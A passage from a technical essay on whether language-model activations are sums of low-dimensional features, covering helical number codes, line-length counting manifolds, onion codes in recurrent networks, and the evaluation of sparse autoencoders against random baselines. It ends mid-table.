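To test whether GPT-J uses the curve, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a problem such as a′ + b and replaced the activation for a′ with helix(a). They then measured how much this raised the score of the correct answer to a + b. For comparison, they repeated the test with the full activation for a, its first nine principal components, and a nine-term polynomial fit. The table gives the largest rise at any layer, for addition and for five other tasks.

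| Task | Full activation | Nine components | Helix | Polynomial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| Is a odd or even? | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix works better than the nine components, even though those components cover as much of the activations' variance as any nine dimensions can. Removing the helix's dimensions harmed addition about as much as removing the number's whole activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit any arrangement. But the helix does worse than the components on the last three tasks, which suggests that the activations contain structure that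 the helix misses.

On a circle, adding numbers means adding angles. With T = 10, 7 is seven tenths of a turn and 5 is half a turn. Together they make 1.2 turns, the same position as 0.2, so the last digit of the sum is 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how GPT-J appears to carry this out. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the curves for a and b to the last token of the prompt. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce the curve for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Adding angles requires products, as in

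cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where in the network GPT-J computes them.

At the last token, they modelled the activation as helix(a) + helix(b) + helix(a + b). If a and b are the only features, the circles in the third term are an interaction, because the effect of raising a by 1 depends on b. If the answer a + b also counts as a feature, the activation is again a sum of features. The same difficulty came up earlier with truth and negation, but the extra feature is easy to justify here because the model has to output a + b.

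The helix also has a limited range. Across the numbers from 0 to 360, the first principal component in GPT-J jumps sharply at 100, so the model seems to represent three-digit numbers differently. A claim that numbers keep a fixed shape therefore needs a stated range of numbers.

### Counting characters in a line

Many texts in a language model's training data have a fixed line width. In these texts, whether a line break comes next depends on how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word fits. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these breaks.

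The average activations after an early layer, taken separately for each character count from 1 to 150, lie along a twisting curve. Six principal components capture 95 percent of the variance in these averages, yet a linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. A linear probe can be this accurate if the curve advances steadily in one direction, however much it twists in others, so an accurate probe for a quantity doesn't show that the model stores the quantity on a line.

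The extra dimensions let attention heads compare two counts, the current count and the line width, through a dot product. When both counts lie on a circle, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, so it peaks where they match. A head can rotate one circle slightly to move this peak to where the current count is, say, five short of the width. If each count were encoded along a single dimension, the dot product would multiply them and keep rising as either grew.

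Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the twisted curves. Several heads with different offsets jointly estimate the characters remaining, and two dimensions cover 92 percent of the estimate's variance. Near the end of the network, the characters remaining and the length of the next word occupy almost perpendicular subspaces. Gurnee and colleagues added the average vector for each number of characters remaining to the average vector for each word length, and found the plane that separates the sums where the word fits from those where it doesn't. When they used this plane to score real activations, a place with a line break scored above one without in 91 percent of pairs. This is some evidence that the two contributions add, though a plane can separate the two cases well even if the contributions interact a little.

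They tested the six-dimensional subspace by removing it from one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. They also took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, subtracted the average vector for that count and added the average for another. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they made the substitution only within the six dimensions.

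*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (2026) follows the subspace through the training of a small transformer that learns only to predict line breaks. Removing the subspace has no effect early in training but starts to have one as the curve forms. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* also found SAE entries in open models whose activation peaks at particular positions in a line instead of rising steadily with the count.

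A single dimension is poorly suited to storing 150 counts. If the model spaced them far enough apart to survive noise, the vector for 150 would be much longer than the vector for 1, and normalisation would remove most of that difference. On a curve, the vectors can have similar lengths but different directions, so length can represent confidence in the count. Gurnee and colleagues regard every feature as having such a magnitude. In the cone of weekdays, for example, the width shows how strongly the feature is active.

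### Positions coded by magnitude

In some recurrent networks, magnitude has a different role. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) report Olah's view that whether features are directions matters more than whether each has only one dimension. Olah wrote that if representations turned out not to be linear in this sense, it would be "back to the drawing board". Csordás and colleagues believe they have found representations that are not linear in this sense.

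Gated recurrent units (GRUs) read a sequence one token at a time and store all the information they retain in a single state vector. GRUs were trained to read up to nine symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then repeat them in order. Networks with between 48 and 1,024 dimensions all got at least 95 percent of the sequences right.

A GRU has gates that control how much of each new input enters the state. In a large network, the gates for particular dimensions closed sharply at particular positions, so different symbols ended up in different dimensions. In a small network, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each symbol entered the state with a smaller magnitude than the one before.

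Csordás and colleagues built a simplified network that shows how this can work. Suppose there are only two symbols, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and each symbol's contribution is 0.4 times as large as the previous one's. The state after two symbols is the first vector plus 0.4 times the second:

| Sequence | State |
| --- | --- |
| A, A | (1.4, 0) |
| A, B | (1, 0.4) |
| B, A | (0.4, 1) |
| B, B | (0, 1.4) |

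To repeat "A, B", the network starts from (1, 0.4). The first coordinate is larger, so it outputs A. It then receives A as its next input and subtracts (1, 0), which leaves (0, 0.4), so the next output is B. This also works for longer sequences, where the contributions are 1, 0.4, 0.16, 0.064 and so on, because each one is larger than all the later ones combined. Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

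No fixed subspace isolates the second symbol. Changing the first symbol from A to B moves the state by (−1, 1), and changing the second moves it by (−0.4, 0.4), along the same line. Any linear readout that doesn't change with the first symbol therefore doesn't change with the second either. The four states lie along this line in the order of the table, with the second symbol alternating between A and B, so a linear probe can classify the second symbol correctly for at most three of them.

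The contributions still add exactly. Replacing the second symbol has the same effect whatever the first one is, and the four-cell test gives (1.4, 0) − (1, 0.4) − (0.4, 1) + (0, 1.4) = (0, 0). The onion code therefore refutes the claim that features occupy separate subspaces, but not the claim that they add.

Csordás and colleagues arrived at this explanation after two others had failed. They first searched for a separate subspace for each position, by training a rotation of the state and assigning each rotated dimension to at most one position. They then exchanged some positions' dimensions between the states of two sequences and checked whether the network repeated exactly the expected mixture. Next, they tried a subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols. Finally, they replaced a symbol at position j by changing the state h to

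h′ = h + sⱼ ⊙ (e_new − e_old)

Here e_old and e_new are learned vectors for the two symbols, sⱼ contains learned scaling factors for the position, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The table shows each intervention's success rate, in percent, for networks with different numbers of dimensions.

| Intervention | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
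| One subspace per position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| One subspace per pair of neighbours | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Scaled vector | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

Removing the exponential decay from the scaling factors reduced the scaled vector's accuracy to 21 percent. The vector depends on the position and on the old and new symbols, but not on the rest of the sequence, so its success with the decay included is evidence that the contributions in these networks roughly add.

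The evidence for the onion code is that the scaled vector works in networks where both searches for subspaces fail. Its success alone isn't enough to identify an onion code, because it also works in the largest networks, where each position has its own subspace. It works there because sⱼ can scale each dimension differently.

Those searches could have failed because the method doesn't work in small networks. To check this, Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs that didn't receive their own outputs while repeating the sequence, which makes peeling impossible. These networks still solved the task with 64 dimensions, and exchanging the subspaces that encode pairs of neighbours worked 95 percent of the time. A linear probe recovered the whole sequence in 89 percent of cases, compared with 1 percent for ordinary networks of that size.

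Csordás and colleagues suggest that small networks use magnitudes because they lack room for a separate direction for every symbol in every position. That doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since the control networks learned a code in 64 dimensions that a linear probe could mostly read. Networks of this size seem to adopt the onion code when feedback from their own outputs makes it usable.

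The ordinary networks also show that a nonlinear probe can fail even when the information is present. A small MLP that decoded the whole sequence at once from 64 dimensions got only 4 percent of sequences right, although the network itself repeated 97 percent correctly. A probe designed to decode and remove one symbol at a time also reached 97 percent.

Csordás and colleagues tested GRUs, not transformers. They argue that the same code could arise in transformers, since a language model has to fit very many features into comparatively few dimensions. But a transformer can use attention to look up earlier tokens, so it has less need to pack a sequence into one vector.

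Gurnee and colleagues' argument against storing a count as a length doesn't rule out onion codes. Normalisation shrinks the whole vector, so it preserves the ratios between an onion code's layers. Precision may be a bigger obstacle, because at a ratio of 0.4 the ninth symbol's magnitude is about 1,500 times smaller than the first's. But Csordás and colleagues found that GRUs easily learn such codes with 16-bit numbers.

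Lee and colleagues count another result, this one from transformers, as evidence against linear representations, alongside the circles and the onion code. Walker and colleagues (2025) report what they call a centroid affinity representation of the token "an" in the last layers of GPT-2 Large, and of handwritten digits in the last layers of DINOv2, a vision model. The circles are on the same list but don't contradict the additive claim, so centroid affinity may not contradict it either. To find out, researchers would have to test whether the contributions add and whether each stays in a small subspace.

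### When a larger subspace empties the claim

If features can have several dimensions, the additive claim is compatible with circles, helices and counting curves. But with no limit on the number of dimensions, the claim fits every possible network exactly, because the whole activation space is a subspace of itself. We could declare a single feature, "the text so far", give it all d dimensions, and set f(x) = h(x) − b. Engels and colleagues require features to be "low-dimensional" but don't specify a maximum.

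Much smaller subspaces are also guaranteed in advance. A feature with m values has m average activations, one for each value, and m points always fit in a flat set of m − 1 dimensions. The table compares m − 1 with the number of dimensions researchers found to be enough.

| Feature | Values | Dimensions that always suffice | Dimensions found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekdays | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Months | 12 | 11 | 2 |
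| Numbers from 0 to 99 | 100 | 99 | 8 |
| Characters in the line | 150 | 149 | 6 |

The averages for 150 counts could span as many as 149 dimensions, so finding that they occupy six is informative. Tense has only two values, so its averages always lie on a line. Finding a "tense direction" in one set of sentences therefore can't be evidence for the claim, but finding the same direction in other kinds of sentences can be.

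The numbers in the last column also depend on how the researchers counted. Weekdays get two dimensions because replacing the position in a plane had almost the full effect on the answer, but this count leaves out the cone's axis. The eight for numbers comes from the formula that Kantamneni and Tegmark chose to fit. The six for character counts comes from a threshold of 95 percent of the variance in the averages. Six components capture only 82 percent of the variance in the weights of probes trained to detect each count.

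Requiring features to be irreducible doesn't limit their dimension either. Suppose a rural setting contributes (1, 0), the river sense of "bank" contributes (0, 2), and the two usually occur together. Their contributions add exactly. But the four possible points form a rectangle that isn't a square, so no rotation and shift makes the coordinates independent or puts every point on one of two perpendicular axes. By the strict definition, setting and sense are a single irreducible feature. Many properties of text are correlated, so someone could keep merging them until one feature filled the space. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical and doesn't account for interventions. A four-cell test would treat setting and sense as separate features, because it would show no interaction between them.

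A limit on the number of dimensions per feature is also easy to evade by splitting features. The helix has eight dimensions, but we could call it five features (the line, the odd-even distinction and three circles), each with at most two dimensions. Any subspace can be split this way into one-dimensional features.

The limit therefore has to apply to a labelled property of the text, such as the number or the weekday, and to all the directions in which changing that property moves the activation. Before measuring, a researcher should choose a limit k for the property, well below both m − 1 and d, and say how to count dimensions. For example, the test could require that k dimensions found in one half of the texts cover 95 percent of the variance between the averages in the other half. A hypothesis about the computation can supply k. For instance, a property that repeats in a cycle should need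 two dimensions. Shuffling the labels, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did, tests the shape of the curve but not its dimension, because relabelling the points doesn't change the space they occupy.

When several properties vary together, their dimension limits should add. If weekday is limited to two dimensions and tense to one, the average embeddings for all 14 combinations should fit in three dimensions. Without these limits, separate codes for weekday and tense could use up to seven dimensions, and a joint code up to 13. Averages that span five dimensions would therefore count against the claim as stated, even though the contributions of weekday and tense might still add.

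The onion code does not fit the claim under any limits that give each position its own dimensions. In a state with 64 dimensions, nine positions can have about seven each, and the search by Csordás and colleagues also allowed any other division. The claim can hold only if the whole sequence counts as one feature. With 30 symbols and nine positions, that feature has about 20 trillion values, so a limit of m − 1 dimensions would exclude nothing, but a limit well below 64 would exclude that feature.

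## What sparse dictionaries leave unexplained and what they find in random networks

Limiting the dimensions of each feature's subspace makes the additive claim testable for one labelled property at a time. But the claim is about the whole activation, so on new texts the features should add up to nearly all of it, leaving a remainder below a limit set in advance. Nobody has a complete list of features, so researchers estimate the remainder with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn their own dictionaries of features.

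### What an SAE minimises and how researchers score it

From an activation h, an SAE computes its reconstruction ĥ in two steps:

z = σ(E h + c)

ĥ = b + D z

The matrix E and the offset c form the encoder, the function σ sets most of the numbers in z to zero, and the columns of D are the dictionary entries. Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(z)

where S(z) measures how heavily the SAE uses its dictionary and λ sets the price of using it.

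In the traditional design, σ is a ReLU and S(z) is the sum of the numbers in z. This penalty makes the numbers for active entries too small. If an activation is exactly one entry of length 1, training minimises (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the SAE returns the vector at 90 percent of its length. Newer designs reduce this shrinkage. JumpReLU SAEs set numbers below a learned threshold to zero and penalise the count of active entries, whatever their size. TopK SAEs keep the k largest numbers and need no penalty. BatchTopK SAEs apply the limit across a whole batch of activations, so k is an average. Researchers call the average number of active entries per activation L0.

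The usual score is

explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. The score is 0 for an SAE that does no better than always returning the average, and 1 for a perfect one. It gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. If one direction carries 90 percent of the variance, an SAE that reproduces only that direction scores 0.9.

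Another score measures how well the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions. Researchers replace h with ĥ during a forward pass, measure how much the next-token loss rises, and compare this with the rise from replacing h with zeros. Suppose the loss is normally 2.0, rises to 2.2 with the reconstruction and to 10.0 with zeros. The reconstruction adds 0.2 to the loss and zeros add 8.0, so the reconstruction recovers 97.5 percent of the loss. Because zeros damage the predictions so much, even a mediocre reconstruction can score well.

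### An error that stops shrinking

If activations are sums of sparse features, a larger dictionary can hold more of them, so the error should keep falling as the dictionary grows. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) starts from a finding by Leo Gao and colleagues that the error instead fits a power law plus a constant. With made-up numbers, the unexplained share of the variance for a dictionary with n entries might be 0.1 + n^(−1/4), which is 0.2 for 10,000 entries, 0.11 for 100 million, and never less than 0.1.

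A constant like this would count against the claim, because no number of dictionary entries would account for that part of the activation. However, the constant is extrapolated from dictionaries of limited size, and it also depends on L0. If 500 features are active and the SAE can use only 60 entries, it will leave an error at any practical dictionary size, even if the activation is an exact sum of features.

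Engels and colleagues studied "dark matter", the variance that SAEs leave unexplained, in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations and used 150,000 of them to fit a matrix B that best predicts the SAE's error h − ĥ from the activation h. They call B h the linear error and the rest the nonlinear error.

The split might be informative because a missing feature can produce linear error, while mistakes by the encoder tend to produce nonlinear error. Suppose activations have two coordinates, one for each of two features, and the dictionary contains (1, 0) but not (0, 1). For h = (3, 2), the error is (0, 2). The error is always h with its first coordinate set to zero, so a matrix applied to h predicts it perfectly. Now suppose the dictionary contains both entries, but the encoder ignores values below 1. Each coordinate of the error then equals the same coordinate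 of h when that value is below 1, and is zero otherwise, which no matrix can reproduce.

On held-out activations, B h explained 15 to 72 percent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. It explained less for larger dictionaries and higher L0. The error's squared length was easier to predict. Outside the first and last few layers, a linear probe on h usually explained 70 to 95 percent of its variance. Large and small SAEs also did badly on the same tokens.

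As dictionaries grew at a fixed L0, the linear error shrank. The nonlinear error stayed at a roughly constant share of the activations' variance in the middle layers and fell somewhat in the others. The fitted curve for the total error levelled off above the nonlinear error, which implies that some linear error would remain however large the dictionary became.

Engels and colleagues explain these results by writing the activation as a sparse sum of features plus a dense component, meaning anything that doesn't lie in a low-dimensional subspace. The SAE's error then contains features it hasn't learned, the dense component, and mistakes in the entries it has learned. They attribute most of the linear error to the missing features and the dense component, and most of the nonlinear error to the SAE's mistakes.

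They checked this on vectors whose composition they knew. They treated an SAE's reconstructions, which are exact sums of dictionary entries, as if they were activations, then removed entries from the dictionary and added noise. Their estimate of the dense component had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise they added to the activations. Their estimate of the SAE's mistakes had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise they added to the reconstructions.

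The check failed when Engels and colleagues used sums of random vectors, with 100,000 vectors in 4,000 dimensions and about 100 active at once. The nonlinear error changed with the number of missing vectors, even though they had added no noise. Overlap between features can cause this. Suppose three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the dictionary lacks only the third. The error is (0.6, 0.8) when only the third feature is active, and zero when only the first or second is. But a matrix that returns zero for (1, 0) and (0, 1) returns zero for every two-dimensional vector, so no matrix can map these activations to their errors. A nonlinear error is therefore compatible with activations that are exact sums of features. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the nonlinear error gives only an upper bound on the SAE's own mistakes.

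Their other tests found fairly small differences between the two parts. They took an SAE whose error was split about equally between the parts and trained a new SAE on each. The new SAEs left 59 percent of the variance unexplained in the nonlinear error and 54 percent in the linear error. Entries for the linear error were also about 5 percentage points more interpretable. Adding either part back to the reconstruction recovered loss roughly in proportion to its size, so neither part is just noise that the model ignores.

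Engels and colleagues also found that a linear probe can predict an activation's squared length almost perfectly, which they call reassuring for the linear representation hypothesis. If the features are (2, 0) and (0, 3), each either present or absent, the probe (2, 3) gives the exact squared length, which is 0, 4, 9 or 13. But a linear probe can also predict squared length well for vectors without any features. In a Gaussian cloud whose average is √5 times as long as a typical deviation from it, a linear probe explains 91 percent of the variance in squared length, because most of that variance comes from differences along the direction of the average, which a linear probe can capture.

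### What the remainder might contain

Rare features are the easiest explanation to reconcile with the additive claim. An SAE gains more from a dictionary entry for a common feature than for a rare one. According to Engels and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic found that how often a chemical element, city, animal or food occurs predicts whether an SAE learns it. The linear error shrinks as dictionaries grow, as expected if it consists partly of rare features. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes SAEs specialised for rare concepts. But rare features can't explain a constant part of the error that remains at any dictionary size.

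Dense features could account for what sparse dictionaries leave unexplained. If a feature is active on every token, a TopK SAE has to use one of its k entries on it each time, so 60 such features would use up an L0 of 60. The additive claim doesn't require sparsity, so it is compatible with dense features that have their own directions, but not with a component that fills the whole space.

To tell these apart, researchers could give the SAE a low-rank dense side channel, as Engels and colleagues suggest. The SAE could use this small set of directions on every token without penalty. If 20 such directions removed the constant, the dense component would occupy a small subspace. The number has to stay small because a channel with as many directions as the activation has dimensions removes all error by construction. Some evidence already suggests that the limit on L0 matters, since the nonlinear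 error takes up a smaller share of the variance in SAEs with a higher L0.

Curved features can also leave an error, because SAEs tend to split them into many entries. An SAE can represent every point on a circle of radius 1 with the four entries (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), usually with two active at a time. It can also space n entries around the circle and use only the nearest one, which leaves an average squared error of about π²/(3n²). If the loss includes a penalty of 0.01 for each active entry, the four-entry solution has a loss of 0.02 at almost every point. The second solution has an average loss of 0.01 plus the squared error, which is less than 0.02 when n is at least 19.

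The penalty can thus favor an SAE that cuts a circle into pieces. The entries that T-Tech found for particular positions in a line of text look like such pieces. Using ten times as many entries divides the squared error by 100 for a circle, but by only about 2.5 for a five-dimensional surface. Over a limited range of dictionary sizes, this slow decline could look like a constant error. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) studies this setting. A curve in a small subspace satisfies the additive claim, so this error wouldn't count against the claim, but the number of dictionary entries would overstate the number of features.

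Poor training is harder to rule out. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries fixed and replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best entries. This reduced the unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. The encoder is therefore probably not the main problem, but the dictionary could still be wrong.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show that a dictionary can miss nearly all the true features even when the data are exact sums of them. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and generated vectors in which 20 features were active on average. They then trained SAEs with the correct size (3,200 entries) and sparsity (an L0 of 20). When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variance. But BatchTopK found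 only 3 of the 3,200 directions, while TopK found 99.9 percent of them. A direction counted as found if some dictionary entry had a cosine above 0.8 with it.

When some features were much rarer than others, as they presumably are in language, all four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other designs recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common. The data contained no noise or interactions, so the unexplained 29 percent came entirely from the SAEs' failure to find or use the right dictionary entries.

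The data had few dimensions for the number of features. For 20 active features out of 3,200, the compressed-sensing estimate k log(m/k) gives about 100 dimensions before multiplying by a constant, and the data had 100. But TopK's success with equally common features shows that the directions could be learned.

A remainder of this size in a language model therefore doesn't refute the additive claim. It would count against the claim only if it persisted on new texts when researchers raised L0, allowed multi-dimensional features and a small dense channel, and used a training method that recovers the true features from artificial sums. None of the SAE results above meets these conditions.

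### Dictionaries of random vectors

High scores need as much scrutiny as low ones. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions in which part stayed random. Most of these experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, dictionaries with 73,728 entries, and 500 million tokens of training text.

In one version, they fixed the dictionary entries at random directions and trained only the rest of the SAE. In another, they fixed the encoder's directions and trained only the thresholds and the dictionary. In a milder version, which they call soft-frozen, they trained the dictionary entries but kept each one at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

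The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. The probe column gives the accuracy of a classifier that detects a concept, such as a sentiment or a profession, from a single dictionary entry. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing column measures whether changing entries can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

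| SAE | Explained variance | Probe | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen dictionary | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random dictionary, matched to the activations' covariance | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random dictionary, all directions equally likely | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

A random dictionary explains 43 percent of the variance largely because it has so many entries to choose from. These activations have 2,304 dimensions, where a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given vector. Among 73,728 random directions, however, the best 160 have cosines of around 0.066, and their squares add up to S ≈ 0.69. Each direction also adds a component unrelated to the vector, so a sum weighted by the cosines explains about S/(1 + S), or 41 percent, of the vector. This estimate holds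 even for a vector with no structure, so an explained variance of 40 percent would not be evidence for features.

The trained SAE's explained variance of 0.852 is well above that. Korznikov and colleagues found a statistically significant advantage for trained SAEs in all 30 comparisons across two models, three layers and two SAE designs. Some of the advantage is unrelated to features, because a random dictionary reaches 0.570 just by favouring the directions in which activations vary most.

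The soft-frozen dictionary comes closest to the trained one, but it's a weaker null model (a model built so that the claimed structure is absent) than it seems. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that a given feature lies within the permitted range of any entry is below 10⁻³¹⁵. However, an entry of length 1 can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random start and still have a cosine of 0.6 with any perpendicular direction it learns in training. If four such entries are equally active for the same feature, their random parts partly cancel, and their sum has a cosine of about 0.83 with that feature. The soft-frozen dictionary can therefore learn real features by spreading each one over several entries.

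With fully random dictionaries, only the probe results come close to those of the trained SAE. I think this is because probes depend on when an entry is active. The encoder determines that, and Korznikov and colleagues did train the encoder. An entry could be active when a real concept is present and still add a meaningless vector to the reconstruction, so probe accuracy can't show that the entry's vector is that concept's contribution.

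Interpretability scores have the same weakness. A language model produces them by describing an entry from texts that activate it, then using the description to predict which other texts will activate it. BatchTopK scored 0.90 when fully trained and 0.88 when soft-frozen. Even with a random encoder, about 30 percent of entries scored above 0.7.

The results also vary between layers. In layer 19 of the same model, the trained SAE's probe accuracy was 0.806, compared with 0.730 for the better random dictionary, while all the editing scores were between 0.49 and 0.52. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

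### Networks with random weights

Training an ordinary SAE on a network that has learned nothing can also produce a false success. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with the same models before training, and with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a control, they gave a trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so that two occurrences of the same word had unrelated vectors.

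For each SAE, they scored the interpretability of 100 entries. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped across the layers, while the control scored close to chance. Explained variance was also often similar for trained and random networks, and often far lower for the control. In the smallest model, the random versions had relatively low interpretability scores. Earlier work had also found a clear difference between trained and random networks for a one-layer transformer and for models of chess games.

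The loss score can't help here, because a random network predicts badly whether it receives the activation or the reconstruction.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how specific the entries were. For each entry, they took the share pₜ of its total activity that fell on each token t and computed the entropy

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

An entry that responds only to "Tuesday" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to all seven weekdays has 2.8 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks. It tended to be lower in random networks and didn't rise in this way, so their entries mostly detected one or a few tokens. High entropy alone doesn't indicate abstraction, since the control's entries also had high entropy but were uninterpretable.

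The random networks' scores aren't necessarily errors, because these networks may satisfy a simple version of the additive claim. Language is already sparse, since any given word is absent from most texts, and a random matrix, like any linear map, preserves sums. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random MLPs can also make their inputs look sparser. They leave open which of these effects explains their results.

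A random network is therefore a good null model for testing whether training produced the features, but a poor one for testing whether activations are sums. The control with fresh random vectors is better for testing whether activations are sums, because it removes the tokens' consistent contributions at the input.

### Which evidence the baselines rule out

A dictionary's entries can be interpretable even if the network hasn't learned the corresponding features, and probes on single entries can be accurate even if the dictionary's vectors are wrong. Explained variance is evidence only to the extent that it exceeds that of a random dictionary with the same size and L0. Even then, it shows only that the activations have some structure, which may not be additive. For example, a trained dictionary could do better than a random one because the activations form clusters.

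Successful steering doesn't show that the features cover the activation either. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes a common procedure that changes the value of one dictionary entry, decodes the result and adds back the original reconstruction error, h − ĥ. The unexplained part of the activation reaches the next layer unchanged, so steering can work however large that part is.

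An SAE's interpretability is also a poor guide to how well it steers a model. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ranked 90 SAEs by interpretability and by usefulness for steering, and found a rank correlation of 0.298. In a random pair of these SAEs, the more interpretable one is also better for steering about 65 percent of the time.

Dictionary entries that respond to many different tokens with a common meaning are still evidence that training has shaped the features, provided such entries are rarer in random copies of the same network. Trained SAEs also still differ from fully random dictionaries. In layer 12, for example, the trained SAE had an editing score of 0.720, while the best random dictionary scored 0.562. But neither result tests whether the features' contributions add together.

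### When two dictionaries disagree

Training an SAE from a different random seed can produce a different dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues cite work by Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. These SAEs can still be equally good at reconstruction. Across three seeds, the variance explained by the fully trained SAE in the table averaged 0.852, with a standard deviation of 0.001.

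This kind of disagreement between SAEs doesn't refute the claim that embeddings are sums of features in subspaces. Suppose a feature occupies a plane. One SAE has entries along (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and another has the same four directions rotated by 45 degrees. Both reproduce every point in the plane exactly. No entry in one has a cosine above 0.71 with any entry in the other, so the entries don't match, even though both sets span the same plane. The claim is about subspaces, so the relevant comparison is between the spans.

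The disagreement is evidence against a one-to-one match between an SAE's entries and the model's features, but it doesn't settle whether the features themselves are unique. Korznikov and colleagues point out that finding a sparse dictionary is computationally hard and that, under weak conditions, the problem has more than one solution. But their artificial data had only one set of true directions, and most of the SAEs missed nearly all of them. Two SAEs that fail this way could easily disagree even when there is only one correct answer.

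To find out why two dictionaries disagree, a researcher could combine them and train a new encoder with the same L0. If each dictionary had found different rare features, the combined one should leave a smaller error than a single dictionary of the same total size. If they had divided the same subspaces differently, the combined dictionary should have little advantage.

Agreement between seeds is weak evidence too. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* describes SAEs trained on a small MLP that forecasts the volatility implied by option prices. The network's inputs have known properties, though it isn't a transformer. The usual methods found five families of concepts that recurred across seeds, including interest rates and the price of the underlying fund. Linear probes on the SAE's entries also partly recovered four of the known properties, with R² values between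 0.27 and 0.49 on new data.

The study then compared the effect of changing each family's entries with the effect of changing randomly chosen entries. Only the family that describes how far an option's strike price is from the current price had a larger effect than its random baseline, at 4.49 times the baseline. The other four families had effects at or below their baselines, although they had appeared with every seed.

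## Whether the model uses the subspaces

As the volatility model shows, a feature can appear in every dictionary researchers train even though the network makes little use of it. Researchers therefore need to separately test the additive claim's fifth commitment, that changing one feature's contribution changes the output as a real change in that feature would.

### Readable but unused

A probe can read information that earlier layers wrote to an activation even if no later layer reads it, in which case it doesn't affect the output. Suppose the third coordinate of an activation encodes tense, but every later weight on that coordinate is zero. A probe gets the tense right every time, but changing the coordinate doesn't change the output. An earlier layer may have used the information, or the information may be a by-product, like the XOR of "Alice" and "not".

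A probe can also score well by detecting a property correlated with the one it was trained to find. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out that if French texts were mostly about men, a probe for gender could partly learn to detect French.

A probe that reads the right feature may still not show how to change it. According to *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026), the values of a feature can be linearly separable without any consistent direction leading from one to another. Suppose two present-tense sentences are at (0, 0) and (0, 4), and their past-tense versions are at (1, 4) and (1, 0). The first coordinate separates the tenses perfectly, but the step from present to past is (1, 4) for one sentence and (1, −4) for the other, which is nearly the opposite direction.

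The model probably leaves few directions in the residual stream completely unused. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) looked for directions after layer 8 of GPT-2 Small that have no effect on any later component, and found none. It is therefore more useful to ask how much a feature affects a particular output than whether it has any effect at all.

### Adding, removing and swapping

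Three interventions test whether a model uses a subspace at a given layer.

| Test | Prediction if the model uses the subspace | Counts against use | Ambiguous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add a vector (sufficiency) | The output changes as if the feature had changed | A realistic push does nothing, though replacing the whole activation works | The expected change, or no change after a small push |
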